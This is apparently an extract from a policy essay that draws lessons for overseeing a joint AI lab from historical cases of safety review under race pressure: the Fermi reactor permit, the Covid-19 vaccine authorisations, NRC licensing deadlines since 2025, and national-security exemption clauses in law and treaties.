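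The plants could also undo their decisions more easily. When Hanford went back to longer cooling, its releases fell, and the iodine already on the ground had nearly all decayed within three months. The waste in the Techa lasts far longer because some of its radioactive elements have half-lives of about thirty years. If a joint lab released a model's weights too early, the result would be closer to the Techa case, or worse, because people could keep copying the weights.

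## A safety committee overruled: the Fermi reactor in 1956

The health staff at Hanford and Mayak answered to the managers whose schedules they questioned. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a more independent source of advice on new reactors, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee's members were part-time experts, mostly from universities and industry, who reviewed proposed reactors and wrote to the agency's general manager about their hazards. They had no veto over permits, which were decided by the AEC's five commissioners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had also made the commissioners responsible for getting private companies to build reactors.

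By 1956 many members of Congress thought the companies were too slow. Britain was about to open Calder Hall, the first industrial-scale nuclear power station, and the Soviet Union had run a small one since 1954. A bill by Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, both Democrats, would have made the AEC build several kinds of power reactor itself. Gore spoke of "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat", according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history by two staff historians of the US nuclear regulator who had free access to its files. President Eisenhower's administration wanted private industry to do the work, so Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, needed to show that industry was making progress.

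### The letter of 6 June

The most ambitious private project was a fast breeder reactor that a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, wanted to build on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor. The reactor was to supply 100 megawatts of electricity. The AEC's only experimental breeder, EBR-I in Idaho, supplied less than two, and in November 1955 part of its core had melted during a test.

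In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core gets hotter, which partly limits the heating. Under some conditions in EBR-I, heat instead sped up the reaction, which made more heat. Analysts blamed fuel rods that bowed as they warmed. The safeguards committee did not think anyone had established the cause clearly enough to rule out the same fault in Cisler's much larger design.

The committee heard Cisler's engineers on 3 June 1956 and sent its letter three days later. It had seen no calculation showing that the reactor was unsafe, but it said there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that the missing experiments could be finished before the planned start in 1959 or 1960, even if the AEC did more of its own research. The committee in effect put the burden of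 proof on the company.

All the members agreed to this wording, though they differed on whether more experiments would settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the optimists, was about 95% confident that they would, and said that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks thought the lack of a prototype was the only serious safety argument against the project. He wrote that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype reveals problems nobody has thought to test for.

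Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the national importance of the program. This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that the people who weigh the benefits have not already committed themselves. More than a month before the committee met, Cisler had set the groundbreaking ceremony for 8 August, and in mid-June he invited President Eisenhower and Strauss.

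### Who could read it

On 28 June Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House committee that controlled the AEC's money, told Strauss that the US was losing its lead and cited the Detroit project as an example of delay. Strauss defended the AEC by answering that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would be there, although the AEC had not yet approved the reactor.

The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the safeguards committee's conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee. Murray wanted the subcommittee to restore the money it had just cut from safety research. He also went privately to Senator Clinton Anderson, chair of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which both houses of Congress oversaw the AEC.

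Anderson asked for the full letter. The commissioners sent it with a request that he keep it "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for it and was refused. But Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing staff, had given a copy in mid-June to the company that wanted to build the reactor in Michigan, so the company could read the full advice for nearly four months while the governor could not. When the commissioners learned of this in the autumn, they released the letter and admitted that asking for secrecy had been a mistake.

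The AEC had reasons for secrecy. Price said the letter was one step in a long exchange, in which his staff and the committee revised the conditions until both were satisfied, and would mislead anyone who read it alone. Willard Libby, another commissioner, feared that good experts would not serve if their individual positions became public. Neither reason explains why the applicant had the letter.

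### Three votes to one

The company answered the letter on 11 July by promising many of the experiments the committee wanted. Price's staff agreed that the evidence was insufficient, but expected the company and the AEC to solve the problems during construction. In early August three commissioners voted for a permit to build, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before it received a separate licence to operate. Harold Vance, one of the three, said that they were doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", but that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". Murray voted no and asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the others refused. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, four days before the ceremony.

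Rogers McCullough, the safeguards committee's chairman, did not think the commissioners had overruled it. He told his colleagues that the AEC was tying its own research to the project and that the result was "temporarily a happy solution". The committee's letter had been mainly about running the reactor and had not asked the AEC to refuse a construction permit. Murray and the permit's other critics read the letter differently, because the AEC's own rules required reasonable assurance, before construction, that the reactor could run safely.

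Both readings fit the facts, because the commissioners postponed the decision the letter was about. They moved the hold point, where work must stop until someone gives permission, from before construction to before operation. The final safety standard stayed the same, but this was still a relaxation, because the company could now start building with less evidence than the AEC normally required.

The influence of foreign rivals is harder to judge. In Mazuzan and Walker's account of the vote, no commissioner mentions Britain or the Soviet Union. Fear of falling behind reached the AEC through Congress, where it had become an argument about whether the government or private companies should build reactors. Strauss's wish to prove that private companies could build them probably mattered at least as much as that fear.

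### The objectors

Almost everyone who objected to the permit wanted nuclear power, and several wanted it sooner than Strauss did. Holifield had called for a "crash effort" by the government to take the lead, and now accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner". These positions were consistent, since he wanted the government to build the first reactors at remote sites. But the House had sent his bill back to committee, by 203 votes to 191, less than two weeks before the permit, and an election was coming. Anderson had a long personal feud with Strauss. On the day the AEC issued the permit, he and Holifield met a labour official to discuss how to fight it, and Anderson later urged Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to intervene.

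Three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned the AEC on 31 August. Reuther said that if the reactor was safe, it had the unions' blessing. Governor Williams, who had been angry in July, accepted his own advisers' view that the permit's conditions were adequate.

The letter became public because people who agreed about the goal disagreed about who should reach it, and some of them disliked each other. The members of a joint lab might also quarrel while agreeing that the lab must hurry, and one of them might leak a report that embarrasses the others. But a treaty can't count on that happening, and in this case the letter's release didn't stop the reactor.

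The unions did win a public hearing, the first on the safety of any American nuclear plant, which ran from January to August 1957. Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, questioned four members of the safeguards committee, and all four stood by the letter. Price had warned the AEC's consultants that testifying for the unions might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no nuclear expert did so voluntarily. During the hearing the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. Anderson's committee refused to authorise the money and gave $1.5 million to fast-reactor research in the AEC's own laboratories instead.

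Construction continued, and the AEC confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled the permit illegal by two votes to one, but the company obtained a stay and kept building. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that the AEC could wait until the company applied to operate the reactor to make its definitive finding on safety. The justices did not decide whether the reactor was safe.

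The unions had argued that a large investment would create irresistible pressure to let the reactor run. The AEC called this "quite absurd", because the company knew it was risking its own money. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, agreed with the unions that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Members of a joint lab could create the same pressure by approving a training run on condition that the tests come before release. By the time the tests were due, the lab would have spent the money and the rival program would be further along.

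### The melt of 1966

The AEC licensed the reactor to start at low power in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

The accident is weak evidence that the committee was right. The fault the committee had studied most closely, the reaction that sped up with heat, did not cause the melt. A loose piece of metal did, and that is the sort of trivial detail Brooks had warned about. The AEC's staff had predicted that gaps in knowledge would be very unlikely to endanger the public as long as the containment building was sound, and nobody outside was harmed. But the accident was much smaller than the worst ones the committee had considered, so it hardly tested that prediction. The delay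 that worried Vance, a few more years of experiments, would have done the country little harm, since the reactor produced hardly any electricity and American utilities built other types.

### What the 1957 law changed

Anderson had his staff study the AEC's licensing procedures, and the AEC tried to prevent new legislation by making voluntary changes. It began publishing its own summaries of safety questions and made it easier to ask for a hearing, but it still opposed routinely publishing the safeguards committee's reports. In March 1957 Anderson introduced a bill that went further, and Congress adopted its main points that summer in the Price-Anderson Act. The act made the committee a statutory body of up to fifteen members and required it to review every application for a power reactor. It also required the AEC to publish the committee's reports, apart from classified material, and to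 hold a public hearing on each application.

This dealt with the secrecy, because the commissioners could no longer avoid unfavorable advice by not asking for it, or share it only with the applicant. As with a joint lab's members, publication gives the commissioners more to lose by overriding the advice. It also lets outsiders compare the advice with the decision. But experts who know that everyone will read their letter may settle their doubts in private meetings before they write it.

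Under the law, the commissioners still appointed the committee's members and could still grant a permit against its advice. Had the law been in force in 1956, the same three commissioners could have approved the reactor after receiving the same letter, as long as they did it in public. The AEC also remained responsible for both promoting nuclear power and overseeing its safety. Price and the AEC's chief lawyer had argued that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the people developing reactors. Anderson's staff found these arguments fairly persuasive for the time being, and Congress did not split the AEC until the mid-1970s, when it created today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

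The same act that made the safety advice public also weakened a financial reason for companies to heed it. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and the companies said they could not carry the risk beyond that, so the act had the government pay up to $500 million more. An AEC study of March 1957 estimated that the worst accident it examined, at a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a large city, would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The few experts willing to guess put the yearly probability of a major release between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion per reactor, but the study said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Holifield had argued in 1956 that the insurers' caution was itself a warning and that government cover would let companies take undue risks.

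Publication worked to the extent it did in the Fermi case because people outside the AEC could act on what they read. The opposition party controlled Congress, the unions could go to court, and the Joint Committee could withhold money. If the governments in a joint lab all wanted speed, the readers in a position to act would be their parliaments, their courts and the states outside the treaty. The governments would also have a better excuse for secrecy than Strauss had, because a full report on a model's weaknesses could help the rival program.

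## Deadlines set before the review ends: vaccine regulators in 2020 and the US nuclear regulator since 2025

The commissioners who approved the Fermi reactor changed when the company had to prove its case. Officials who want an earlier answer can also set a deadline for the decision without changing the required proof or the hold point. The written standard stays the same, so nobody has to defend a lower one, and the examiners must fit their work into the time they have.

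How much safety this removes depends on what used to fill the time. Suppose a review involves *w* months of waiting, for the applicant's answers or for a committee to meet, and *h* person-months of examination shared among *n* examiners. It lasts

*w* + *h*/*n*

months. Officials can meet an earlier date by cutting the waiting, hiring examiners or examining less, and only the last leaves them knowing less when they decide. People outside see a shorter review in all three cases. The formula also leaves out evidence that only time produces, such as a side effect that takes six weeks to appear.

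Some evidence that fixed dates affect quality comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has worked to target dates for drug reviews since the early 1990s. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the two months before the target date. Drugs approved in those months were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious warnings. FDA staff disputed the data. Drugs that are hard to judge may also take longer to review and be riskier anyway, so the deadline isn't the only possible cause.

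### The FDA and the November election

In 2020 every government wanted a Covid-19 vaccine quickly and could see how far the others had got. Russia registered Sputnik V on 11 August, after trials on 76 people and before the large trial that would show whether it worked. President Trump, who faced an election on 3 November, repeatedly suggested that an American vaccine could arrive before then. In late August the head of the US public health agency asked state governors to help get vaccination sites ready by 1 November.

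The decision belonged to the FDA, which can authorise a product in an emergency if it may work and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had already used that power badly in March, when it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for Covid-19 patients on very thin evidence. It had to revoke the authorisation in June.

For vaccines, FDA staff wrote the standard down in advance. Their guidance asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up, meaning that at least half the people in the trial had been followed for two months or longer after their last dose. The White House received the guidance in September and held it for about two weeks, while Trump said he might not approve it and that it sounded political. On 6 October the FDA published the same two-month requirement in papers for the next meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House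 cleared the guidance that day. Pfizer, which had hoped for results by the end of October, then said it would apply for authorization in the third week of November at the earliest.

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had said he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before anyone had shown that it was safe and effective. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine companies pledged to apply for approval only after a large trial had shown their vaccine was safe and effective. They had a commercial reason, since people won't take a vaccine they don't trust. This makes the case less like a joint lab's, because the applicants sided with the regulator. The equivalent would be a joint lab's director publicly refusing to release a model early while every member government asked for it.

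Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November. In its trial of about 44,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with Covid-19. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the following evening. According to press reports, Trump's chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner that day to authorise it by nightfall or resign, though the commissioner disputed this account. The FDA already had the trial evidence, so any threat could have sped up the decision only by hours.

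### The EMA and Britain's head start

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, was closer to the position of a joint lab's safety authority, because the governments, the European Commission and the companies all wanted a quick approval. On 1 December the EMA announced that its expert committee would give an opinion on the Pfizer vaccine by 29 December. Britain authorised the vaccine the next day, after its own regulator had reviewed the data as it came in. The EMA responded that its procedure required more evidence and more checks than an emergency authorisation. Germany's health minister, whose country is home to Pfizer's partner BioNTech, said publicly that he wanted a decision before Christmas. On 15 December the EMA brought the committee's meeting forward to 21 December, saying the company had sent more data. The Commission authorised the vaccine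 on the day of the meeting.

Hackers stole EMA documents that autumn and passed them to journalists, which gives us some idea of how this felt inside the agency. In January 2021 Le Monde reported an email in which a senior official described a call with the Commission on 19 November as tense and at times unpleasant, and took it as a warning of what would follow if the EMA disappointed people. In March the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported that the EMA's quality reviewers had found a problem with the vaccine in the same weeks. About 78% of its active molecule, messenger RNA, was intact in the batches used for the trial, but only about 55% in some of the first commercial batches. The reviewers filed two formal "major objections" with Pfizer. By 25 November newer batches were back up to 70 to 75%.

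The EMA said that the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it, so the emails may not be fully reliable. If they are accurate, reviewers felt the pressure but raised their objections anyway, and the company fixed much of the problem before the decision. The emails don't show what the committee would have done on 21 December if the better batches had not arrived. The EMA told the BMJ that there were too few damaged molecules to pose a safety risk, but it did not publish the lowest level of intact molecules it would accept, so outsiders couldn't check whether that level had changed.

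### How the vaccines turned out

In 2020, companies and regulators saved time mostly by cutting out waiting. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start early. Companies overlapped trial phases that they normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. If the vaccines had failed, governments would have lost a lot of money, but regulators would have had the same evidence.

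The exception was long follow-up, a requirement the FDA relaxed. It normally expects at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, but it authorised Pfizer's with a median of two months of follow-up. The full licence came only in August 2021. The staff chose two months because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks.

Pfizer's trial would probably still have missed the vaccine's effect on the heart if it had run for a year. In spring 2021 doctors in Israel and the US noticed inflammation of the heart muscle in young men, usually within days of the second dose. Most of them recovered quickly. Estimates for the group at highest risk vary several-fold around one case in 10,000. A trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect only if the effect strikes more than about one person in 7,300, and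 few of Pfizer's volunteers were young men. Regulators found the problem by continuing to monitor safety after tens of millions of people had been vaccinated. They found a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines in the same way, and several countries restricted or stopped the use of those vaccines.

However, a group at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year. That figure comes from a model, but even a number several times smaller would still suggest that a delay of some months would have led to a great many deaths. The critics who wanted the FDA to move faster also had a point, since about 2,500 Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day while the agency prepared for its advisers' meeting.

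Sputnik V may also have been a good vaccine. Its developers reported 92% efficacy in February 2021, though outside scientists questioned their data and the EMA never approved it. But nobody could have known in August 2020 whether it was good. In a poll in early 2021, most Russians said they did not want to take it.

### Eighteen months to decide on a reactor

The pressure on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lasted longer and gone deeper than the pressure on vaccine regulators in 2020. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. The main one, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on any extension of an existing licence within a year. It also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to rewrite all its regulations. The NRC may pause the clock on a reactor decision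 only if the applicant fails to do something, and a cap on the fees it charges by the hour enforces the deadline. The order calls for staff cuts and also commits the US to keep its "leading reputation for nuclear safety".

Trump justified the change partly by pointing to rivals. He blamed the NRC for ignoring the "geopolitical costs" of avoiding risk. In a companion order, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (Federal Register, 2025), he cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and noted that 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries. The fourth order has the Energy Department designate certain AI data centres as critical defence facilities (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, 2025).

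The NRC has five seats, and its commissioners serve fixed terms so that no president can easily replace them all. Three weeks after signing the orders, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden, said the dismissal was contrary to law and precedent. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, is a former NRC inspector. Trump gave him the post in January 2026, according to POWER, a trade magazine.

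Nieh explains the reforms much as Trump does. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), he attributed them to the "urgent demand for more electricity" from AI, data centres and industry. He also cited the support of the president, both parties in Congress, investors and a growing number of states. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Nieh defended the NRC's autonomy at a conference where he also said that regulators must license reactors more quickly. He may be right on both counts, but the NRC's autonomy is not tested while its chairman wants the same speed as the president.

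This is close to the case of a joint lab whose members all agree. The main difference is that a bipartisan 2024 law had already directed the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. So the change of direction began before the orders and has a democratic basis that a council's vote in one alarming week would lack.

### Test reactors by the Fourth of July

Trump's third order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the Energy Department approve test reactors without the NRC if the department controls them and they don't sell electricity. The order set a goal of three reactors going critical (sustaining a chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. For each approved project, the department forms a team to help the applicant. The team includes everyone with the power to oppose the application, and its members report directly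 to the Secretary of Energy.

The department met the goal. POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) lists four reactors that started up between 4 June and 4 July, the last of them twenty minutes into 4 July. Three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory, although the order had described a program outside the national laboratories. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account, puts the year's total of new small designs at seven by late November, including two experiments at a federal site in Nevada.

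The date marked the country's 250th birthday and had no technical basis. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the program, concedes this but defends the tests. It argues that nuclear companies used to get into trouble because their first real test of a design was a full-scale commercial plant, where every unsolved problem was most expensive. Harvey Brooks had made the same objection to the Fermi reactor, so the program seems to fill a gap.

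The deadline was also easier to meet safely than it sounds. Several of these reactors ran at zero or very low power, which produces little heat or radioactive waste, so a fault would have endangered few people beyond the staff. The harder tests come later and have no well-known deadline. Freedom Bunker reports that in late October the department approved the safety analysis for Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos reactor, the first such analysis to cover full power, and that a readiness review was still under way in late November.

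The weaker point is the reuse of test results. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies reuse the department's test data and analysis in commercial licence applications. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* describes objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and from state energy bodies in Oregon and New York, which feared that the rule could bypass independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself, and it added a passage to confirm that safety standards had not changed.

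Reusing good data saves time harmlessly, but Trump's order tells the NRC not to revisit risks that the department has already dealt with, and the department's judgement comes from a team whose job was to help the applicant. The department's haste matters little if the NRC's examiners look again, but otherwise any gap in the first review will carry over into the second.

### Licences, staff and rules by November 2026

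Reviews have become faster. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) reports that in September the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor design, after 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36. The company still needs a licence to operate the reactor. POWER counts 18 extensions of operating licences in the year after the order, one of them after a review of under twelve months. NEI's *Nuclear Executive Orders*, a statement by the industry's trade association, lists several faster reviews that it says kept safety high, and partly credits the 2024 law.

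The NRC did this with fewer staff. Freedom Bunker, which favours the changes, cites figures from the GAO, Congress's auditors. Staff numbers fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, as about 740 people left and the NRC hired 270. It dismissed four of those who left, and most of the others retired or resigned. Bradley Crowell, a commissioner, told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns. Most of the people the GAO spoke to were not worried about safety, but the auditors thought it was too soon to tell whether the new methods make up for the lost staff.

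Suppose a 36-month review used to consist of 16 months of waiting and 20 months of work by 30 examiners, or 600 person-months. If 25 examiners remain and the limit is 18 months, they can do at most 450 person-months of work, even with no waiting. Either the new methods would have to make the other quarter of the work unnecessary, or the examiners would have to skip it. The 36 months, the 18 months and the rough size of the staff loss are real, and the other figures are assumed. With fewer examiners and half the time, cutting the waiting may not be enough.

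Defenders of the reforms reply that much of the old work was unnecessary. In 2010 the NRC had about 4,000 staff and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Trump objected in his order that hourly fees reward long reviews. NRC officials told the GAO that better methods could save about 300 full-time posts, which would offset more than half of the net loss. The defenders also argue that slow licensing harms people, because coal and gas plants pollute the air while reactors wait. The lab members make a similar argument about a reckless rival, but the defenders' version is easier to check because epidemiologists can estimate deaths from air pollution.

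The rewriting of the rules has itself become a review that must finish by a set date. In March the NRC expected to publish 21 proposed rules by July and to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Trump had wanted all the proposals by February. The largest, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing described in Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), did not come out until July. In early September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* noted that the NRC had still not quite finished proposing rules. This left the NRC less than three months to read and answer objections to the last proposals before the deadline.

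Public objections have still had some effect. The NRC's final rule on licensing hearings, published on 3 November, sets target dates for finishing them, usually within about a year. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped its plans to restrict people who appear without a lawyer and to make objectors argue their whole case before a judge had agreed to hear it. But an objector who raises a new issue after the target date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, so a flaw in a reactor design may count for less if somebody notices it late.

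On 17 November the NRC moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had written the letter on the Fermi reactor. Congress made the committee's reviews compulsory in 1957, so the NRC can't abolish them, but it can limit the committee to the minimum that the law requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer automatically review extensions of old reactors' licences, would stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, and would lose the right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask for its advice. The committee's chairman supports the change, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

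The radiation rule comes closest to an open change of standard. Nuclear plants must keep workers' doses below a legal limit, and then as far below it as is reasonably achievable. The NRC has proposed to drop the second duty. Nieh told Federal News Network that the standard for safety "is not changing", and compared the duty to a law that tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit. The duty is vague, as he suggests, but it is one reason most workers' doses are far below the limit of 5 rem a year. The proposed rule would relax the standard even though the limit stays the same, because a plant could let doses rise several-fold without breaking it.

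KCBX's *Bonta signs letters opposing nuclear regulation changes* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of twelve states have objected to these changes. Heather Hoff, who leads a pro-nuclear group and distrusts the Trump administration, read the proposals and concluded that they remove duplication without affecting safety. Von Hippel (2026) warns in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection* that the administration is giving visibility to a fringe theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. Nieh says the rule doesn't try to settle what small doses do. That makes the timing harder to defend on scientific grounds, since the evidence is no clearer than before the order.

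### When the date arrives before the answer

In these cases, speed was harmless when it came from cutting waiting time or putting money at risk. It threatened safety when examiners saw less or the rules allowed people more exposure. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, but they can learn more from what officials do when a deadline arrives before the evidence. In 2020 the FDA let the election pass without authorizing a vaccine. The EMA moved its decision to an earlier date, but only after the missing data had come in.

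The NRC has also moved a review deadline. Orano, a French company, wants to build a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. The NRC had planned to finish an expedited review by April 2027 but has added about two months. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that Orano answered only about half of the NRC's questions on time and that the agency wanted more information on the plant's structural design. The plant also had less in common than the NRC had expected with an earlier design that had justified the fast schedule. This is a good sign, but only a mild test of the NRC's willingness to delay, since the company had asked for more time and says the delay won't affect its plan to start operating in 2031.

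A harder test would be a reactor whose owner has answered every question, while an NRC engineer still has a doubt in the seventeenth month. Trump's order doesn't pause the deadline for that. She could still recommend refusal, because the order requires a decision by a set date but doesn't require approval. A deadline does little harm to safety if an unfinished review counts as a refusal. But refusing at that point would take more courage than asking for another three months, and the commissioners who would have to back her know that Trump fired Hanson.

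The accident record won't soon show whether the NRC's reviews have become too short. If hurried reviews raised the yearly chance of a serious accident at a new reactor from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, ten such reactors would still have a 99% chance of running for ten years without one, compared with 99.9% at the old level of risk. Vaccine regulators found the heart inflammation within about six months because so many people had received the vaccine and doctors were reporting cases. If a joint lab released an AI model after a shortened test, millions of users would expose its common faults just as quickly. A rare and catastrophic fault could stay hidden for years, and meanwhile the members could cite a clean record when they asked for the next short test.

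## Exemption clauses that a rival can trigger

An NRC engineer who still has a doubt in the seventeenth month at least has a rule that applies to the reactor she is reviewing. An exemption clause makes a rule stop applying when an official declares that a stated condition exists, such as a threat to national security. Officials who use the clause break no rule, because the text allows it.

The founders of a joint lab would have good reasons to want an exemption clause, because governments might refuse to sign a treaty without one or might leave it in the first emergency. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model of trade agreements to show that an escape clause can make an agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that a government has to give something up to use it. Otherwise, governments will use it whenever the rule is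 inconvenient. In a joint lab, a clause that members could use without giving up much would be another quiet way around the safety authority's order, like a budget cut.

Exemption clauses differ in how much discretion they give the official who invokes them. Under an open clause, the official only has to declare that the condition has been met for the whole rule to lapse. A closed clause limits the suspension and lists the parts of the rule that nobody may suspend.

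### National security in US environmental law

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids US agencies to do anything likely to threaten the survival of a protected species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied it strictly and stopped a nearly finished dam at Tellico, Tennessee, to save a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee, mostly of senior federal officials, that can exempt a project. Ordinarily, at least five members must agree, among other things, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of sparing the species. The committee refused to exempt the Tellico dam, and Congress then exempted it by law. The committee has granted two exemptions under the ordinary procedure, for a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and for 13 timber sales in Oregon in 1992. The government gave up the timber exemption after a court challenge.

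Section 7(j) of the Act bypasses all of this. The committee has no discretion and "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defence finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". Congress did not define national security, set an end date or require the secretary to publish evidence.

No defence secretary used section 7(j) for 47 years, until Pete Hegseth made a finding in March 2026 that covered oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. Environmental groups had gone to court there over the danger to Rice's whale, a species with perhaps fifty animals left. The committee granted the exemption on 31 March. Government biologists had already found that drilling could continue if the industry took steps to avoid hitting whales with ships.

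Opponents can challenge the committee's exemptions in a federal appeals court. But section 7(j) leaves the committee no choice in its vote, and American judges usually defer to the executive on national security. Until 2026, the clause went unused mainly because no secretary wanted to be the first to use it.

The Clean Air Act has a narrower clause for toxic air pollution. Under section 112(i)(4), the president may exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years after finding that the technology to meet it "is not available" and that the exemption serves national security. He can renew it any number of times and must report each exemption to Congress. Congress wrote the clause in 1990, and no president used it until April 2025, when President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from a tighter limit on mercury and other pollutants. By the end of that year he had added chemical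 plants, medical sterilisers, iron-ore processors and others. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set up an email address where companies could ask for an exemption.

Both limits in the clause turned out to be weak. The coal plants' two years begin in July 2027, when the tighter standard was due to take effect, so an exemption granted in April 2025 runs until July 2029. And in 2024 the EPA had found that most coal plants already met the new limit on fine metal-bearing particles, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that the technology isn't available. A factual condition is a better safeguard than a bare reference to national security because outsiders can see when it's false, but they also need someone who can rule on it. The usual route for challenging an agency's decision doesn't apply to the president, so the groups that sued over these exemptions had to look for another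 one.

Other clauses in the clean-air and waste laws let the president exempt federal facilities, such as military bases, if he finds this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and he must report it to Congress every January. Presidents have used these clauses sparingly. Jimmy Carter used them in 1980 to house Cuban and Haitian refugees at a fort in Puerto Rico. In 1995, after workers at the secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of hazardous waste, Bill Clinton exempted the base from disclosing classified information under the waste law. He and his successors had no reason to let the exemption lapse, and they renewed it every year for more than two decades.

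Treaty clauses can be just as open. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. Governments argued for decades about whether anyone could review such a claim. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found one between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 another panel found no emergency that justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US rejected the ruling and appealed to a body that had no judges because the US had blocked their appointment.

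### Rights that no emergency suspends

The best-known closed clause is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976 with more than 170 parties. Article 4 lets a government suspend some rights, which lawyers call derogation, in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and suspend no more than the situation strictly requires. It must also immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it is suspending and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. Seven articles can never be suspended. They protect the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, and recognition as a person before the law, and they forbid torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive punishment.

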